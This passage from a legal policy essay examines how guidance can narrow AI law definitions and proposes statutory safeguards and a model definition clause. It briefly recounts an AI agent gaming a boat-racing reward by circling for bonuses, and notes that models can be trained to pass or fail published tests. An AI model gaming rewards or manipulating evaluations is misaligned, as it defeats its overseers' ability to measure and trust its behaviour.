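The most recent of these cases is the UK Supreme Court's *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). A convicted sex offender challenged guidance on when the police may tell members of the public about a person's convictions. He argued that it should have been clearer about when officers must first ask that person for comments. The court ruled against him. The test is whether a policy authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people it addresses, and officials need not remove every risk that someone will misapply the law. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2021),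 whose members acted for the government, noted that the judges had rejected a looser test based on whether a policy created an "unacceptable risk" of illegality.

The judges described three kinds of unlawful policy. In the first, officials misstate the law in a way that leads readers to break it. In the second, they fail in a duty to give accurate legal advice. In the third, they choose to give a full account of the law, but an error or omission makes it misleading. If an English regulator published the Commerce memorandum for developers, it would be the first kind, because a developer that followed it would release a model without the required report. If the regulator sent it only to its own staff as a complete explanation of "deploy", it would more naturally be the third kind, since staff are expected to follow such instructions without taking their own legal advice. But guidance that merely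 failed to mention free models would probably be lawful.

### What a successful challenger gets

An American court that rejected the memorandum could set it aside entirely, or only as it applied to models that outsiders can use. It could also just declare what the law means. A safety group would need the court to set the memorandum aside. A declaration limited to the parties, like the one that ended New Hampshire's Wire Act case, would do little for the group, which has no duties of its own for the declaration to clarify.

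Even then, the department could decline to pursue the free website, citing its budget this time, and *Heckler* would normally protect that decision from judicial review. But after the judgment, the developer could no longer claim for future releases that official guidance had misled it, and a later administration could enforce the law against it.

In the English cases, the value of winning in court depended on what the challenger needed from officials. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government told Parliament that it would not appeal and would ask the American authorities to act on Laker's application (Hansard 1977). Skytrain began flying that September. The dairy farmers also seemed to have won, and the minister referred their complaint to the committee only eight days after the judgment (Hansard 1968). The committee largely agreed with them, but in March 1969 the minister's successor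 decided not to carry out its recommendations. Laker already had its licence and mainly needed the government to stop obstructing it, whereas the farmers needed the minister to act. Someone who defeats a narrowing is usually in the farmers' position, because the law protects the public only if officials then enforce it.

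## Writing safeguards into the statute

Because litigation is a slow and uncertain remedy, a drafter should try to write a definition that is hard for official guidance to narrow. Every safeguard has drawbacks. Few have had a real test in AI law, so most evidence on whether they work comes from other fields.

### How legal proxies drift from their purpose

The Institute for Law & AI's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains why definitions of new technologies so often stop working. It borrows an idea from AI safety research, where engineers distinguish between what they want a system to do, what they specify and what the system does. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would try to win. The agent scored more by driving in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race.

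A law has a purpose, a text and an effect, which depends on how officials interpret and enforce it. The text usually relies on a proxy for what legislators care about. The article calls a rule misspecified when its effect fails to serve its purpose. An official who narrows a definition changes the law's effect but not its purpose or text.

New technology can also narrow a definition, even if officials do nothing. In 1992 Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but it excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives from the definition of a digital musical recording. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that its ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the text anyway. Nevada's 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle was instead too broad. It accidentally covered ordinary new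 cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to repeal the law and write a new one.

The article recommends fast updates because a compute threshold can become both too low and too high at the same time. It lists guidance and interim final rules among the ways to avoid the delays of ordinary rulemaking. In October 2023, the Commerce Department used an interim final rule to restrict chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just outside American export controls, and the rule took effect in less than a week. But in 2025 the Treasury used the same kind of rule to exempt almost every company covered by the Corporate Transparency Act.

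A drafter has to decide which changes to the definition should be quick to make. There is a good case for making the definition harder to narrow than to widen, since a wrongly included developer can sue, but nobody may be able to sue if a developer is wrongly excluded.

### Safeguards in the wording

**A capability test joined to the compute threshold by "or"** protects against a strict reading of the compute rules, and against officials who treat a compute figure as the whole test. Article 51 of the EU AI Act has one. Such a test makes the law's coverage less certain. Under a law with a 10^26 threshold, for example, a developer whose model used 6 × 10^25 operations could not be sure the model was outside the law until it had tested the model. Somebody also has to write the tests and keep them up to date.

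**A purpose clause with a rule of construction** helps guard against restrictive readings. RICO, the American organised crime law of 1970, requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its remedial purposes". In 1985 the Supreme Court cited that instruction when it rejected a reading that would have let victims sue only people with prior convictions. But in 1993 the Court said the instruction did not allow courts to apply the law to new purposes, and ruled in favour of an accounting firm. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* found little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. The MP3 case suggests that they probably cannot extend a law to something its text expressly excludes.

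The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE amendments, refers to the law's "underlying purpose" only where it lets the new office add reporting requirements. The office's general power to make rules "as needed" has no such condition, so the reference to purpose limits officials more when they add duties than when they narrow the definition.

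A clause that only named "catastrophic risk" as the law's concern would also be circular. New York defines that term as a risk that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. If an official read "frontier model" narrowly, the law's stated purpose would narrow too. A drafter should describe the harm without using the defined terms.

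Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested wording to guide later updates. One of their examples would require a regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The word "confidently" is useful because an official who is unsure must keep the model within the definition.

**An anti-evasion clause** stops companies from structuring their operations to fit a narrow reading of the law, for instance by splitting training between subsidiaries. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its thresholds. Without such a clause, a literal text can fail quickly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came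 down before completing a circuit.

An anti-avoidance clause can lead to disputes over motive. American law requires banks to report large cash transactions and forbids customers from splitting a payment to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had gone from bank to bank with amounts below $10,000, because the government had not proved he knew that doing so was illegal. Congress removed the need for that proof the same year. In an AI law, the clause should cover splitting and relabelling but not a decision to train a smaller model. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the paperwork has done nothing wrong, and may have built a safer model.

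**A fallback figure** keeps a definition in effect if officials fail to set its number. SB 1047 had one, and the European Commission used a similar device when it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until support tools such as technical standards were ready. "Safeguard" dates in December 2027 and August 2028 would apply if the Commission made no decision, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. But a fallback also makes it easier for an agency to do nothing, because an agency that is content with an outdated figure can leave it in place.

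### Safeguards on changing the figure

If a statute lets officials raise or lower its threshold on stated criteria, they lose their best excuse for narrowing the definition by interpretation, which is that the text is out of date and nobody can fix it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission this power over the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can also update the criteria for designating individual models.

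The same power lets officials raise the threshold too far. Arnold and Bernardo identify three other objections: companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend its reach, and agencies may lack the expertise. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, limits on how far an update can go, and enough staff and data for whoever makes the decision.

A statute that requires reviews should also specify what they must cover. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American agencies often treat compulsory reviews of their rules as a formality, although such reviews often work well in other countries. New York's office must report each year from 2028 and include "recommended updates to this article, if any", so it could satisfy that requirement by recommending nothing. A better clause would require the office to estimate how many models the definition covers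 and to name any very capable ones that it misses.

**Legislative notice or objection** keeps an exemption or a higher threshold from taking effect before anyone can respond. The AI Act lets either Parliament or the Council block a change. An American drafter cannot copy that, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Congress can pass a law to cancel a new regulation under a 1996 fast-track procedure, but the President can veto it, and Congress used the procedure successfully only once in its first twenty years. A waiting period is therefore useful mainly because it publicizes the change. It also delays the change, which is a reason to require it only for changes that remove models from the law.

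### Safeguards on guidance

Requiring officials to **publish their interpretations, consult on them and give reasons** is the natural safeguard against a field memorandum or legal opinion that narrows the definition. A 1997 American statute contains almost exactly the right clause. It requires the Food and Drug Administration to involve the public before implementing guidance that interprets a statute for the first time or makes more than a minor change to an existing interpretation, unless the agency decides that doing so is not feasible or appropriate.

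A drawback of this system is that the agency has left some draft guidance unfinished for years. In 2015 it withdrew dozens of drafts that dated from before 2010. Such a system would be little help to a frontier developer that needed an answer before a six-month training run.

Requiring officials to explain changes to draft guidance may be more useful than requiring them to consult on it. The European Commission consulted widely on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, but it explained only one of the main changes it made between the draft and the final text. A statute could require officials to explain any change that excludes models the draft had covered, and to estimate how many models it excludes.

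**Expiry dates** limit how long a mistaken exclusion can last. The Commission's 2014 guidelines on state aid for companies in difficulty were due to lapse at the end of 2020, but it extended them to the end of 2023 and then to the end of 2025. Expiry dates achieve little if officials can renew guidance with a brief notice, so renewal should require the same reasons and estimates as the original. Expiry also makes planning harder for companies, and useful clarifications could lapse if nobody has time to renew them. Two years would be a reasonable period for guidance on frontier models, which go out of date quickly.

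### Safeguards that let outsiders notice

**A public register of exclusions** would address the most awkward feature of narrowing the definition, that an excluded developer usually doesn't have to tell anyone. The EU has recently argued over a similar register. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a company can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it appears on a list of high-risk uses. The company must document that assessment and enter the system in an EU database.

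In its Digital Omnibus package of amendments, the Commission proposed removing the duty to register. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, had asked for this change and supported it. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the change would encourage companies to claim undeserved exemptions. *AI Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that by the Commission's own estimate each company would save only about €100.

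Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that legislators kept the duty to register, with simplified content, partly because of the data protection bodies' objections. EDRi welcomed this in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) but complained that the register would still be less transparent than before. The dispute shows that registration can require little work, but not that a register deters bad claims, because legislators were amending rules that had not yet begun to apply.

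The Commission must publish a list of frontier models with systemic risk, but it need not list the models it has excluded. A register of exclusions could give each model's name and the ground and date of its exclusion without revealing trade secrets. The register should come with a duty on developers to notify again when the facts change. New York similarly requires developers already covered by its law to renew their disclosure statements every two years or whenever the information changes materially. Such a duty would be more useful for models outside the law, because more training can bring them within it.

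**Independent alerts** help when officials wrongly exclude a model or choose not to look at it. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act's scientific panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to issue an alert that a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. One third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

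Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the scientific panel, so it can also do nothing. The Commission also appoints the panel's members for renewable two-year terms, which could make some of them reluctant to embarrass it. American transport law has a better rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply formally within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty would place very little burden on the Commission.

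**Tests that outsiders can verify** make it harder for a developer or an official to misdescribe a model. The best evidence comes from car emissions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove a Volkswagen diesel fitted with measuring equipment and found that it emitted at least 15 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, although it had passed the official laboratory test. They could test it because anyone can get hold of a car. Outsiders can similarly test the abilities of a model on sale, but they need the developer's records to check its training compute. California asks its Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code (EUR-Lex).

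The more people know about a test, the easier it is to train a model to pass or fail it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that replacing tests that no longer work is not enough, and that regulators need ways to detect when their measurements are losing accuracy. For example, they could keep some test questions secret and compare a model's results on those with its results on the published ones.

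**A right to petition** lets outsiders force a decision when a regulator would otherwise not act. The AI Act gives this right only to providers. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but nobody has a similar right to ask why a model is not on the list. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, any interested person may petition a US federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

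American wildlife law suggests that outsiders use such rights fairly well. *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Brosi and Biber, 2012) found that the species that outsiders had petitioned or sued to protect were at least as threatened as those that officials had chosen themselves. But petitions can overwhelm an agency. In 2010 conservation groups filed one that covered 404 species. An AI law could avoid this by limiting each petition to one model and requiring some evidence about it.

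### The case for flexibility

A drafter who adopted all these safeguards could make the law worse, and the objections are serious.

A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models every year. Maldonado argues that legislators never meant to regulate the roughly 200 models that Epoch AI expects to exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and that doing so would blur the difference between frontier models and other capable ones. The count somewhat overstates the burden, since one company may own many of the models, can cover them all with a single safety framework, and has the heavier duties only if it exceeds the revenue threshold. But officials have limited time, and overseeing harmless models leaves them less of it for dangerous ones.

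Guidance also gives developers certainty. A company with ten employees can check a published compute threshold, but may not be able to afford a legal opinion on what "significant generality" means. If officials had to consult for months before publishing guidance, many would publish less of it, and small companies would suffer most. This argument is stronger in Europe, where the lower tier starts at around 10^23 operations, than in America, where the state laws apply only to models trained with a thousand times as much computation.

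Narrowing a law can also improve it. Read literally, the American law on unauthorised access to computers makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests hundreds of millions of people do every week. Courts eventually read the law more narrowly, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge security researchers who act in good faith. Few people would want a safeguard that would have blocked that guidance.

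Finally, rigid text becomes outdated, as the laws on audio recorders and autonomous vehicles did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes the assumption that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, calling it deeply intuitive and often wrong. On the paper's view, a detailed definition with a dozen safeguards would only write into law a guess about where the danger lies.

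Maldonado's alternative is the capability-based definition that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would update regularly after consulting industry. This would keep the category small, but it would have the same weakness as any standard that rises with the best models. The Center could also narrow the definition by rewriting it, without having to reinterpret anything.

These positions can be combined. A statute can set the kind and degree of harm that concern the legislature and let an agency change the measurements, including the compute threshold and the tests. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute with capability for similar reasons. Officials could still answer developers' questions within days. They would need the slower procedure only for an answer that excludes a model from the definition and is meant to protect its developer from penalties.

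### A model definition

The clause below writes most of these safeguards into a national law. "The Agency" is whichever body enforces the law, and the Schedule would list tests of skills such as hacking and weapons design, with the score on each that counts as dangerous. "Foundation model" is defined as it is in the three state laws.

1. The purpose of this Act is to reduce the risk that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Courts and officials shall read paragraphs 2 to 4 in the way that best serves this purpose, and shall not add conditions to them.
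2. A model is covered if (a) it is a foundation model and its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, or (b) it reaches the score set for any test in the Schedule.
3. Training compute includes all operations used to set the model's weights, to generate and score its attempts during training, and to train any earlier model whose weights it reuses.
4. If people divide the training of a model between them mainly to avoid this Act, the Act applies to each of them as if that person had done all the training.
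5. The Agency may by regulation raise or lower the figure in paragraph 2, or change the Schedule, if the evidence shows that this would better serve the purpose. A change that removes any model from the Act takes effect 90 days after the Agency sends the legislature its reasons and an estimate of the models affected. The earlier figure or test applies until then, and again if a court sets the change aside.
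6. No official may exempt a model or developer in any other way. Guidance that leaves out a model, including a legal opinion or a promise not to enforce, expires after two years. It protects a developer from penalties only if the Agency first consulted the public on it and published its reasons.
7. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and concludes that it is not covered shall run the tests in the Schedule and send the Agency the results and its reasons. It shall do so again if the facts change. The Agency shall publish the model's name and the reason for its exclusion.
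8. Anyone with evidence that a model is covered may ask the Agency to decide. The Agency shall publish a decision with reasons within 90 days, or 30 if the request comes from its scientific panel, and a court may review that decision.

Paragraph 7 of the clause would make developers pay to test many models that turn out to be harmless. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts up to 306 models above that figure by the end of 2028, which gives an idea of the scale. Paragraph 2(b) could in time cover a large number of models too, because a fixed score gets easier to reach. That is the right result if the models are still dangerous, and the Agency can raise the score if defences have improved.

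### Three attempts to narrow it

Suppose a government lawyer issues a restrictive opinion that reinforcement learning counts only if it is "material", and that a model sold for coding is not a foundation model. A developer has a coding model that took 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The first claim fails because paragraph 3 includes reinforcement learning whether or not it is material, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The second is more plausible, since the state definition of a foundation model refers to generality. But paragraph 2(b) applies to any model, so this one is still covered if it reaches the score for hacking.

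If a model falls just short of that score, the opinion would exclude it until somebody petitioned and a court disagreed with the opinion. The developer could not count on protection from penalties in the meantime unless the Agency had consulted on the opinion. Without that protection, the developer might still argue that the government had misled it, because a statute cannot remove the constitutional right to fair notice. The warning in paragraph 6 would weaken that argument.

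Next, the Agency tries to create an exemption by rule for developers that release their weights openly. Paragraph 6 forbids this, and a court would probably reach that conclusion quickly. The Agency might then raise the compute figure to 10^28. It would have to produce evidence, estimate how many models the law would no longer cover, and wait 90 days. The most dangerous models would remain covered under paragraph 2(b) unless the Agency also raised the scores. If the Agency met these requirements, a court found its evidence adequate, and the legislature did not object, the change would stand. The clause can make officials justify a bad update in public, but it can't always prevent one.

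The clause is weakest against a promise not to enforce. If the Agency announced that it would not pursue developers that had signed a voluntary code, those developers would still be covered. The promise would protect them only if the Agency had consulted and given reasons, and it would lapse after two years. A later government could penalise them for what they had done in the meantime if it acted within the time limit for bringing a case. But the clause does not require the present Agency to bring one. Even if a petitioner under paragraph 8 obtained a decision that a model is covered, the Agency could still decline to enforce.

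An unannounced policy would be even harder to address, because there would be no guidance to publish, review or let expire. A legislature could write that the Agency "shall" act when it finds a violation, which would give courts a duty to enforce but would also make the Agency pursue trivial cases. The legislature could also let private citizens sue, but New York and Illinois expressly ruled that out, and many citizens would lack standing in federal court.

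The clause would also not stop a developer from lying about its compute or a legislature from cutting the Agency's budget. If a state adopted the clause, Congress could still override it.
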